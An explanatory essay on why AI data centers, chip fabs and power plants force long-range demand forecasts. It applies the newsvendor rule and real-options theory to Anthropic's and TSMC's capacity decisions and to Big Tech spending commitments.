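# Infrastructure lead times and the AI forecasts that long-lived investments depend on

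## Lead times, asset lives and why builders must forecast

An AI data center houses specialized chips and the cooling, cabling and electrical equipment they need. Companies use the chips to train AI models and run them for customers. People call this capacity compute and measure it in chips, dollars or gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. One gigawatt is about the output of a large power station.

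A data center takes years to build, and so do the factories that make its chips, the plants that generate its electricity, and the lines and transformers that connect it to the grid. Buyers must commit money to each of these well before anyone knows how much AI customers will want when the site opens. Every order therefore has an implied forecast, whether or not the buyer wrote one down. The implied forecast is the level of demand needed for the order to pay off.

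### From the AI lab back to the power plant

Suppose an AI lab wants one more gigawatt of compute in January 2030. The lab may build nothing itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the labs that own no large data centers and buy computing from cloud companies instead. The biggest of these companies are called hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 65% of the cloud market, and Meta runs data centers on a comparable scale, mainly for its own products.

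The lab signs a contract for computing, and the hyperscaler has to supply the gigawatt. It chooses a site, decides whether to put up a building or lease one from a developer, and orders chips. Firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the chips, and firms such as Dell assemble them into servers. Asian firms such as TSMC and Samsung run most of the fabs, the factories that make the chips, and buy their machines from toolmakers such as ASML.

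Each earlier step in the supply chain takes longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2025 that ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, a big upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, and a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. Chips running in January 2030 have to leave the fab during 2029, so a firm that wanted a new fab to make them had to start in 2024 or 2025.

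A new electricity supply requires the local utility to accept the load and build the connection, and someone has to own a plant that generates the power. The plant needs turbines and transformers, which also have waiting lists. A plant builder may not want to order this equipment without a customer, and potential customers may not be ready to sign. Alphabet, Google's parent company, dealt with this by guaranteeing its suppliers' purchases. At the end of June, its guarantees covered up to $7.6 billion of equipment with long lead times for future power agreements (Alphabet, 2026).

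The firms furthest from the users of AI have to make their investment decisions first, with the least information about those users. A chip designer sits between the two and can take on some of the risk with its own money. Hudson Labs, which summarizes company filings, reported that Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter ending in late July 2026, to meet anticipated demand. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief said the company expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028.

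### Lead time, contract term and physical life

Lead time is the time between committing money to an asset and its first useful output, but both points can be hard to date. For a fab, Epoch AI counts from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay, which it admits is vague. The end is also unclear because a fab produces its first chips, many of them faulty, well before it reaches full production. Large data centers have the same problem because builders open them one building at a time. Epoch AI gives four to five years for Hyperion, a Meta site of more than 1.5 GW, but the time to its first working building would be shorter. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, which held over 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days, though one to two years is more usual for a data center of that size.

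Company accounts give a rough measure of how much money is tied up during lead times. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet owned $122.8 billion of assets that it had not yet put into service, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier.

The contract term is the period over which a customer has promised to pay for an asset or its output. Physical life is how long the asset can keep working. An asset may lose its value sooner if something better comes along, and one that loses its value before its owner has recovered the cost is called a stranded asset. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), gives lives of four to six years for AI chips, roughly 20 for data center buildings and often 25 or more for power infrastructure. These are the periods over which owners usually spread the cost, so they are only a proxy for physical life.

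The table shows these periods for the one-gigawatt site that opens in January 2030. The order dates use Epoch AI's lead times, and the last column uses Lee and Greenbaum's asset lives. The contract lengths come from deals that Alphabet and Meta have signed.

| Asset | Order placed | Paying contract ends | Life ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2026 to mid-2029 | Any time: renters pay by the hour or commit to a minimum spend | 2034 to 2036 |
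| Building | 2027 to 2028 | 2048 to 2050 | About 2050 |
| Power plant | 2024 to 2028 | 2032 to 2056 | 2055 or later |

Epoch AI's half-year lead time for chips applies to orders of up to about $1 billion. Large buyers now commit much earlier. By June 2026 Alphabet had signed long-term supply agreements that it expects to run through 2030. The building's contract in the table is based on the leases that Meta signed in July 2026, worth about $68 billion, which BTW Media reported as starting in 2027 and 2028 and lasting 18 to 20 years. Alphabet's energy contracts run from two to 26 years. For power plants, the table uses the historical American range of two to six years, while Epoch AI estimates two to three because it expects AI demand to clear some of the usual obstacles.

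At the unit prices in Lee and Greenbaum's model, one gigawatt of data centre capacity needs about 280,000 chips at $80,500 each including servers, or about $22 billion in total. The building adds about $15 billion and new generating capacity $2.5 billion. More than half the money therefore goes on equipment that lasts four to six years. Generating capacity lasts longest and may need to be ordered first, but it accounts for about a sixteenth of the total.

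### Why the periods force a forecast

A company that could buy compute overnight could respond to demand as it changed, without forecasting it. Small users are nearly in this position. Epoch AI notes that Google Cloud takes reservations for chips at between six hours' and three days' notice. But these users can do without a forecast only because the cloud company made one when it bought the chips.

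A buyer facing a lead time has to decide today how much capacity to have when the asset arrives, and errors in the forecast growth rate compound over the wait. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's yearly spending on compute grew by a factor of about 2.2 between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Suppose a buyer expects its own needs to grow at that rate, but the true factor turns out to be 1.5 a year. With a six-month lead time, the buyer orders 1.48 times today's capacity and needs 1.22 times, an excess of about a fifth. With a three-year lead time, it orders 10.6 times today's capacity and needs 3.4 times, so about two thirds of the order has no use on arrival. At five years, the same error in the growth rate makes the order nearly seven times what the buyer needs.

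A forecast can also be right about the amount of demand but expect it too early. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has compared the present build-out to the early days of Amazon's cloud business, when the company invested for years before demand caught up. That investment worked out well, but Amazon had to carry the cost in the meantime, and its outlay was much smaller than today's.

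Builders of long-lived assets must forecast even further ahead, because the first year of operation recovers only a small part of the cost. Lee and Greenbaum give the example of a $50,000 chip whose owner spreads the cost over five years, at $10,000 a year. If better chips make it uneconomic after three years, the owner still has $20,000 to recover. People disagree about whether this will happen often. Rental prices for Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips are high enough to suggest useful lives of five or six years, though Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge that a temporary shortage of compute may be keeping those prices high.

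Over 20 years, a data center building will house perhaps four generations of chips, most of which nobody has designed yet, so its owner has to guess what kind of machines it will hold as well as how many. Lee and Greenbaum report that even data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

Contracts determine who has to forecast demand. A developer with a 20-year lease from Meta on a building that lasts 20 years hardly needs a view on AI, only on whether Meta will keep paying the rent. Meta has to forecast AI demand instead. When a contract is shorter than the asset's life, the owner bears the risk for the remaining years. The owner of a power plant that runs for 25 years, with a two-year contract, still needs a view on the other 23, though that view need not be about AI because electricity has other buyers. A cloud company that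 rents out chips by the hour bears almost all the risk itself. A contract can also outlast the asset. A tenant with a 20-year lease on a building full of chips that last five years will have to buy new chips several times or pay rent on empty space.

### Announcements, options and commitments

Not every large number in the news is a bet in this sense. What matters is the price of backing out.

Someone who announces an investment and does not follow through risks little beyond embarrassment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Epoch AI recalls that investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief, and the figure did not commit anyone to spending. Yearly plans for capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on buildings, machines and chips, are firmer because signed orders usually cover much of the total, but companies still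 revise them freely. With its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) raised its 2026 range from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, attributing the increase mostly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data center costs that support future years. By the summer the range was $130–145 billion.

An option is a paid right to buy something later, without an obligation to do so. The usual example in this industry is a slot reservation, a paid place in a manufacturer's production schedule that is not yet a firm order. A developer who finishes one building and holds land and permits for three more has something similar. The holder risks only the fee, so an option is evidence that the buyer thinks high demand is possible, but not necessarily that they think it is likely.

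A commitment is an order, lease or contract that costs money to leave. Alphabet's energy agreements generally include what it calls "substantive termination fees" and take-or-pay terms, under which the buyer pays for a minimum quantity whether or not it uses the power. The headline sum can overstate the commitment. A company that can leave a $100 million contract for a $30 million fee has committed only $30 million, and one that has to pay in full may still be able to sublet the building or resell the power. Some promises require payment only if something else happens. Alphabet has agreed to put $20 billion into a private company if that company meets certain milestones by 2030. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's third-quarter filing also includes $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other firms' data centers and power equipment. The provider of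 a backstop pays only if the main payer defaults.

### The sums involved

The five largest spenders plan capex of up to $828 billion in 2026: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). By Bloomberg's count, reported at the end of October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, made up of $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*).

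That total is imprecise. The companies report on different bases, and some of the money buys things other than data centers. Bloomberg's July count of $2.4 trillion left out Oracle, so part of the rise since then comes from adding a company. Alphabet's purchase commitments did grow, from $707.0 billion in June to $924.4 billion in September. Commitments along the supply chain can't be added together, because a hyperscaler's order to Nvidia and Nvidia's order to its own suppliers may pay for the same chips. Most of these commitments do not yet count as debt. A Morgan Stanley analysis described in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) found that seven companies, including Nvidia, had roughly $3 trillion of commitments off their balance sheets and about $770 billion of debt and leases on them.

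Commitments this large and long raise three questions. What would have to happen to AI demand for them to pay off? How much can an outsider infer from them about what the companies expect, given that a company may also order out of caution or fear of a rival? And since much of the compute supply of the early 2030s depends on orders firms are placing now, which government measures can still change that supply, and how soon?

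## How a capacity purchase turns a forecast into a number

A buyer of capacity usually considers a range of possible demand but has to order a single amount. The simplest model of this choice is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller buys papers in the morning, cannot get more during the day and throws away any left in the evening. Ordering exactly the number the seller expects to sell is usually a mistake, because being one paper short costs a different amount from having one left over.

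### The newsvendor rule

Let F(x), the vendor's forecast, be the probability the vendor assigns to demand being x or less. If F(120) is 0.7, then 120 papers is the 70th percentile of the forecast. Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short and Co the cost of having one unit too many. A vendor who pays $1 for a paper and sells it for $3 loses $2 of profit on each missed sale and $1 on each leftover copy, so Cu is $2 and Co is $1.

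Suppose the vendor plans to buy Q papers and considers buying one more. With probability 1 − F(Q), demand exceeds Q and the extra paper gains Cu. With probability F(Q), nobody wants it and it costs Co. The extra paper is worth buying as long as

Cu × (1 − F(Q)) > Co × F(Q).

The left side falls as Q grows and the right side rises, so the vendor should stop where the two are equal. Rearranging gives

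F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

The fraction on the right is the critical fractile, the best percentile of the demand forecast to buy at. Here it is two thirds, so the vendor should order enough to meet demand on two days out of three. If the two costs are equal, the best order is the median forecast. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) suggests the same rule for deciding how many servers to reserve for a scientific job.

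For an AI lab, the unit can be one dollar of compute. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock offering in October allows a rough estimate of the two costs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute. If the next dollar of compute earned as much as the average one, Cu would be $1.07, Co would be $1, and Anthropic should buy at about the 52nd percentile of its forecast.

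That average includes the compute Anthropic uses to develop new models, which brings in no money at the time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.28 billion. If Anthropic is turning customers away and would use the next dollar of compute to serve them, that dollar would bring in about $6.80, and the critical fractile would be about 85%. Both estimates leave out salaries and other costs. They also treat unused compute as a total loss, although a lab can use it to train models, and counting that use would raise the fractile. On these numbers, a lab that could survive any loss should buy its median forecast or more.

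### Buying for the 10th percentile

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a much more cautious policy at a New York Times conference on December 3, 2025, where he spoke of the industry's "real dilemma" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending*, 2025). According to *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, in the newsletter Sources, he said that data centers take one to two years to build, so Anthropic already had to decide how much compute it would need in 2027. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to between $8 billion and $10 billion, and he did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. If Anthropic bought too little compute, it would lose customers to competitors, but buying too much could bankrupt it. He wanted to buy an amount that would be safe even in the 10th percentile scenario.

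If this is a newsvendor choice, the critical fractile, Cu / (Cu + Co), is 0.1. Co, Anthropic's loss on a dollar of unneeded compute, is then nine times Cu, its loss on a dollar of missing compute. With Cu at $1.07, Co would have to be about $9.60. The direct loss on a dollar of idle compute is at most a dollar, so the other $8.60 or so would have to come from indirect damage, such as bankruptcy or raising money on terrible terms. A company that bought this way would also expect to run short of compute nine times out of ten.

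In the fuller quotation in The Decoder, Amodei said of the 10th percentile scenario, "we think we can pay for it." This suggests a different rule, which limits the risk of bankruptcy. Anthropic would buy as much compute as seems profitable, provided that the chance of being unable to pay for it stays below about 10%. This rule doesn't account for the cost of having too little compute.

The two rules can lead to very different orders. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave a simplified model of a lab's finances. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains new models. The lab can pay its bill as long as revenue is at least $100 billion, if we ignore its other costs. If $100 billion is the 10th percentile of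 its revenue forecast, the purchase meets the limit on bankruptcy risk, yet the lab has bought enough compute for sales of $150 billion. It could serve $300 billion of demand if it gave all its compute to customers. So a lab that is safe in its 10th percentile scenario may have bought enough for its median forecast. Higher margins widen this gap, and Amodei said in December that his margins determined how much buffer he had.

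Amodei talked about paying for the compute and never about selling all of it, so the limit on bankruptcy risk is the more natural reading. Later events do little to settle which reading is right. In May 2026 he said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and seen 80-fold growth, and VentureBeat quotes him giving this as the reason for the company's "difficulties with compute." The 80-fold figure is an annual rate. Revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter, and four such quarters would multiply it by 81. A newsvendor buying at the 10th percentile would expect shortages, whereas Amodei called the growth "too hard to handle," which suggests he did not expect them. But a tripling in three months would have surprised almost anyone.

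Anthropic then rented all of Colossus 1 from Elon Musk's SpaceX, a rival, and gained 300 megawatts within the month (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*). A buyer who can get compute at short notice loses less by ordering too little, because Cu becomes the extra price of buying late plus the loss of any customers in the meantime. But compute is available at short notice only if someone else has built more than they need.

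### Tenfold growth, fivefold growth or a year's delay

Amodei explained in the February interview why Anthropic did not simply extrapolate its own growth. The company started 2026 with about $10 billion of yearly revenue. Tenfold annual growth would bring that to $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, while fivefold growth would bring it to $50 billion and then $250 billion. He said no hedge could save Anthropic if it committed to $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) highlights his warning that being off by a year would bankrupt the company.

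This example leaves no margin because the company spends all its hoped-for revenue on compute. In his simplified model, $1 of compute supports $1.50 of revenue, so $667 billion of compute would be enough for $1 trillion of sales. The table uses that ratio to show what is left of a year's revenue after paying for compute, in billions of dollars. It ignores all other costs and assumes that half the compute always goes to training, which caps sales at $450 billion for the smallest purchase.

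| Yearly revenue demand at the end of 2027 | Buys $1 trillion of compute | Buys $667 billion | Buys $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (tenfold growth) | 0 | +333 | +150 |
| $800 billion | −200 | +133 | +150 |
| $250 billion (fivefold growth) | −750 | −417 | −50 |
| $100 billion (tenfold growth, a year late) | −900 | −567 | −200 |

With a normal margin, revenue of $800 billion would not be a disaster, so that part of Amodei's warning depends on his choice of numbers. Fivefold growth or a year's delay would still be ruinous for a company that had bought for tenfold growth. Compared with buying $300 billion of compute, buying $667 billion earns $183 billion more with tenfold growth and loses $367 billion more in each of the two worst cases. Leaving aside the $800 billion case, the larger order is worth it only if tenfold growth is at least twice as likely as the two worst cases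 together. The newsvendor rule gives the same answer. Each dollar of compute earns a profit of $0.50 if there is demand for it and loses $1 if there is none, so the critical fractile is one third.

Amodei chose to buy enough compute for "hundreds of billions, not trillions" of revenue, and accepted that Anthropic might not be able to serve all its customers. He said the amount allowed for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for tenfold growth every year. So far, revenue has grown faster than tenfold a year. Second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year, while tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have reached about $32 billion at the end of June. However, Kahn notes that Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little notice while much of its compute bill is fixed.

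### Patel's objection

Patel thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's views about AI. Anthropic had predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI systems would have the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center." Patel argued that a company that believed this would want the biggest data center it could get. Anthropic's restraint seemed to him to fit an expectation of slower progress.

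Amodei answered that there were two separate delays. He was fairly sure that the technology would arrive within a few years and had a hunch that it would take one or two. He was much less sure how long the revenue would take after that, and thought it could be one year, two, or conceivably five. In medicine, he said, even if an AI could invent a cure for every disease, someone would still have to test the drugs, manufacture them and get them approved, and getting Covid vaccines to everyone took a year and a half. He had seen large companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool unusually quickly, but still months behind individual developers, because legal and security teams had to approve it.

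Patel replied that the geniuses need not wait for customers, since they could start their own companies or do AI research for the lab. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns, because a model's quality grows with the logarithm of the compute spent on it. A lab that raises its training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion trains on 1.4 times as much compute and gets only a slightly better model. When Patel asked about a competitor that bought $1 trillion of compute a year while others bought $300 billion, Amodei conceded that it would gain something but said it might go bankrupt first.

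In newsvendor terms, Patel and Amodei disagree about Co. Patel thinks that compute without customers would still be very valuable if the AI running on it were good enough. Amodei is concerned with whether that value turns into cash before the bills are due. I think a company with suppliers to pay needs revenue or willing investors, and a research breakthrough is only one thing that might bring them in.

 

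Amodei's answer is consistent, but it means Anthropic's orders are a poor guide to its views on the technology. AI that arrives in 2027 and takes three years to earn money produces revenue in 2030, and so does AI that arrives in 2029 and takes one year. A company would order the same compute in both cases. Patel made a similar point when he said Amodei's worldview seemed compatible with trillions of dollars of value being ten years away. Amodei rejected that timeline. He found it hard to imagine that AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030, and he said the industry was already building at a pace consistent with that.

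### Why one purchase fits many forecasts

Suppose an outsider learns that a company has agreed to pay for $300 billion of compute a year, and wants to know how much demand the company expects. The newsvendor rule gives one equation, F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co). The outsider knows the quantity Q, but not the forecast F or the costs Cu and Co.

A $300 billion purchase is consistent with any forecast, however optimistic or pessimistic, that gives some chance to demand below that amount and some chance to demand above it. If p is the chance that demand is below $300 billion, then $300 billion is the best purchase when Cu / (Cu + Co) = p. Some pair of costs always satisfies this equation, because the fraction can take any value between zero and one.

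Knowing the costs would help, but it would fix only one percentile of the forecast. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, illustrates this. It suits quantities that grow by multiplication, and two numbers describe it, the median and the spread, sigma. Its 10th percentile is the median times e^(−1.28 × sigma). All the forecasts in this table lead to a purchase of $300 billion a year.

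| Median forecast | Sigma | Relative cost of errors | Percentile bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 0.82 | Buying too little costs 4 times as much | 80th |
| $300 billion | Any | Equal | 50th |
| $500 billion | 0.40 | Buying too much costs 9 times as much | 10th |
| $1 trillion | 0.94 | Buying too much costs 9 times as much | 10th |

The last two rows have the same costs, but their medians differ by a factor of two. A sigma of 0.94 means a very uncertain forecast, with an 80% chance that demand falls between $300 billion and $3.3 trillion. Amodei's remarks in December suggest a somewhat narrower forecast. If his $20 billion to $50 billion was an 80% range for one year, and any error in the growth rate repeats in the second year, the top of the two-year range is 6.25 times the bottom and sigma is about 0.7. A buyer who ordered $300 billion, the 10th percentile of their forecast, would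 then have a median forecast of $750 billion.

If the company is limiting its bankruptcy risk, a reader can infer even less about its forecast from its order, because the limit depends only on what happens in bad scenarios. Two companies that agree about those scenarios will buy the same amount when the limit binds, even if one thinks there is a 40% chance of $1 trillion in demand and the other thinks there is no chance of it.

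The leaders of other AI companies describe their costs very differently from Amodei. In September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate," but that building too slowly was the greater risk (Fortune, 2025). That puts Meta's critical fractile above 50%, so it may be ordering more than it expects to need. Meta can also afford to overbuild more easily because it has a large advertising business.

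OpenAI's Sam Altman went further in November 2025, calling the risk of too little compute "more significant and more likely" than the risk of too much, according to PC Gamer. "More significant" means that Cu is greater than Co, and "more likely" means that demand will probably exceed Q. If both are true, the next unit is worth buying, so OpenAI either intended to order more or was held back by something, such as a shortage of money or chips.

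A later memo to OpenAI's investors, described by taekim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, puts OpenAI's compute at 1.9 GW in 2025 and Anthropic's at an estimated 1.4 GW. Since the two labs sell similar products, the gap may mean that OpenAI expects more demand, but it could equally come from Altman worrying more about shortages and Amodei more about bankruptcy.

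An outsider learns more about a company's forecast when the company buys capacity on several terms. An option costs less than a firm order if demand falls short, so it has a lower Co, and the company should hold options up to a higher percentile of its forecast. If the outsider knows the prices, the firm orders and options together give two percentiles, which is enough to calculate the median and sigma of a lognormal forecast.

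### When to wait and when to order early

Unlike the newsvendor, who has one chance to buy, a company that builds data centers or power plants can usually order later, when it knows more, and this changes what its orders imply. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) studied a company that can build a project at any time but cannot undo it, while the project's value fluctuates at random. Because building ends the chance to wait and see and possibly avoid a loss, the company should build only when the project is worth clearly more than it costs. For reasonable assumptions, they found that this means waiting until it is worth about twice its cost.

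Dixit and Pindyck (1994) set out the theory in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. The project's value has to reach β / (β − 1) times its cost, where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( ((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ² ).

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the yearly volatility of the project's value and δ is the income lost each year by waiting, as a share of that value. With r and δ both at 4% and volatility at 20%, β is 2 and the project has to be worth twice its cost. At 40% volatility the multiple rises to about 3.7. If δ also rises to 20%, perhaps because competitors are taking the customers, the multiple falls to about 1.5. An AI company in a race may therefore have little reason to wait, even though its market is very uncertain.

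This theory assumes that a project starts earning as soon as the company pays for it. In *Investment Lags*, Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) added a lead time and found that uncertainty can then make companies invest earlier. A company that waits for good news before it starts building will miss the first years of high demand. The more uncertain demand is, the more those years might be worth. Greater uncertainty also makes the bad outcomes worse, but a company that can abandon the project limits its losses. With a long enough lead time, the risk of missing a boom can outweigh the benefit of waiting.

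This example shows both effects. A data center costs $100 million, and in a year it will be clear whether demand is high or low, with equal odds. A company can order now, or wait a year and order only if demand is high. With a one-year lead time, a company that waits misses the first year of high demand, which is a third of the project's value in that case. The table gives the expected profit in millions of dollars, ignoring interest.

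| Lead time | Value if demand is high | Value if demand is low | Order now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| One year | 180 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| One year | 240 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| One year | 240 | 0 | 20 | 30 |

Without a lead time, waiting is better because the company avoids a $40 million loss half the time. A one-year lead time makes ordering now better. In the third row, demand is more uncertain, but the company can always sell the building for $60 million, and the advantage of ordering now doubles. In the last row, the company cannot sell, and waiting is better again. Bar-Ilan and Strange's result therefore applies best to buyers who can resell or sublet what they ordered, and less to a lab with take-or-pay contracts.

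Some companies also hold back because new capacity would hurt their existing business. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models a power company in Texas that decides how fast to build while data center demand grows unpredictably and plants take an uncertain time to finish. Each new plant lowers the price of electricity, which reduces revenue from the plants the company already owns. At some point that loss exceeds what another plant would earn, and the company does best to stop building even though demand is still growing. A power company that orders no turbines may therefore have the same forecast for AI as the lab that is short of electricity.

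## Chip factories: how suppliers decide years ahead

When Anthropic ran short of compute, it rented 300 megawatts from SpaceX within a month, but a chipmaker that runs short of capacity has to build a fab, which takes years. The most important chipmaker for AI is TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips other firms design). It had $122 billion of revenue in 2025 and plans to spend $60–64 billion on capital investment in 2026. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, has to decide how many fabs to build before his customers know how many chips they will sell.

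### From a customer's forecast to a finished chip

A designer such as Nvidia first has to pick a manufacturing process. TSMC calls its newest ones 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer, and a smaller number means a newer generation that fits more transistors into the same area. Designers need two or three years to learn to use a new process fully, so they talk to the foundry long before they order. Wei said in the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that these talks now start at least two to three years ahead. TSMC has more than 500 customers, and he thought it probably had the widest view of demand in the industry.

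TSMC's planners add up their customers' forecasts and check the total against their own estimate of the whole market. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," Wei told analysts in July 2026, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He believed that every customer was honest but that a chief executive's job is to be aggressive. Double counting can also inflate the total. If two chip designers each expect to supply the same data center, their sincere forecasts can add up to twice the real demand.

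The planners' estimate then becomes a capex budget. TSMC puts 70–80% of its 2026 budget into advanced processes, about 10% into specialty chips and the rest into packaging, testing and related work. In the January *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the year's spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and a little in 2027, as TSMC was building for 2028 and 2029.

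Some of the money goes on lithography machines from ASML, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. Epoch AI estimates that delivery takes 12 to 18 months. ASML has to forecast too. In July an analyst on TSMC's call said ASML had just announced an expansion, for 2028, of its capacity to build extreme ultraviolet machines, which advanced chips need. He asked whether TSMC's rivals might take the extra production slots. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, had said that the company plans with its toolmakers well in advance and that he foresaw no bottleneck. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that by then he was calling equipment supply tight. On the same call Wei said that TSMC would adopt ASML's next generation of machines in 2030, when he expects them to be mature and cheap enough.

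Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build. After the building is finished, it still takes a long time to start producing chips. TSMC had completed construction of its second Arizona fab by January 2026, spent the rest of the year moving in and installing machines, and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

The ramp, in which engineers raise output and reduce the share of faulty chips, takes another one to two years. For example, TSMC began volume production on its 2-nanometer process in the last quarter of 2025. The process brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, and TSMC plans to more than double its yearly capacity for this family of chips in 2027. In July Huang expected the 2-nanometer ramp to take three to four percentage points off TSMC's gross margin in the second half of the year.

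Finished wafers then go through packaging, which joins AI processors to memory, and testing. Either step can be a bottleneck. In July Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and that testing machines were in short supply. He welcomed a competing packaging technology, because chips that another firm packages still use TSMC's wafers.

A fab for an existing process takes three to five years to go from the decision to build to full output. A fab for a new process takes five to seven, including the time to develop the process. TSMC can get some extra output sooner by running its fabs more efficiently and by converting machines from the older 5-nanometer process to 3-nanometer. It is also closing two old fabs and reusing the space. These measures are its main source of growth in 2026 and 2027.

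### Why the spending made Wei nervous

On the January call, an analyst asked Wei how he had weighed the possibility of an AI bubble, since TSMC was putting up so much of the industry's capital. "I'm also very nervous about it," Wei answered. He said that investing the planned $52–56 billion carelessly would be a "big disaster."

He had spent three or four months questioning his customers and their customers, the cloud companies that buy the finished chips. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and one said it had attracted users to its social media. He looked at their finances and found them "very rich." When he asked about electricity, they told him they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that he should worry about making more chips instead.

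These answers are weaker evidence than they sound. The cloud companies gain if TSMC builds too much, because they get plentiful chips and do not pay for the empty fabs. Their wealth shows they can pay for this year's orders, but a fab that opens in 2028 depends on their orders continuing into the 2030s. Wei said he did not know whether the industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, though AI demand looked endless to him.

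Since then he has added checks that depend less on what customers say. By July TSMC was tracking the construction, locations and server racks of AI data centers to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. In October Wei said that TSMC had sent its own teams to check building progress and power supply at American data centers, and that the results were good. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) also cites a less encouraging report from June, which found that builders had started work on only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026. Site visits can help TSMC establish whether its chips will be installed, but it cannot check in advance whether the people using those data centers will pay enough to justify the next order.

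TSMC also depends more on AI than it used to. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 57% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 68% a year later, while smartphones fell from 30% to 21%. An advanced fab can make phone or car chips if AI demand weakens, so TSMC's implied forecast covers more than AI demand. But the more of its capacity AI takes up, the less likely it is that other customers could make up for a drop in AI orders.

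### A year of upward revisions

TSMC publishes a forecast of growth in its revenue from AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, from 2024 to 2029. It also publishes forecasts of its capital spending and sales for the current year.

| Date of forecast | AI accelerator revenue, growth per year, 2024–2029 | 2026 capex | 2026 sales growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mid-40s percent, or "a little bit better" | No figure yet | No figure yet |
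| January 2026 | Mid-to-high 50s percent | $52–56 billion | Close to 30% |
| April 2026 | Unchanged | Toward the high end of $52–56 billion | Above 30% |
| July 2026 | Higher, with no number | $60–64 billion | Slightly above 40% |
| October 2026 | No new number in the opening remarks | $60–64 billion | About 44% |

The change in the first column between October and January means that TSMC raised its forecast of AI accelerator revenue in 2029 by about half. At 45% a year, revenue grows 6.4-fold in five years, and at 57% it grows 9.5-fold. In July Wei stopped giving a number because, he said, demand kept increasing.

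TSMC's capital spending plans also grew more than the company had expected. In October 2025 Huang thought it unlikely that spending would jump in any single year. TSMC spent $40.9 billion in 2025, and its current plan for 2026 is 47–56% higher. Wei attributed the July increase mainly to pressure from demand and secondly to higher machine prices, so part of the extra money buys no extra capacity.

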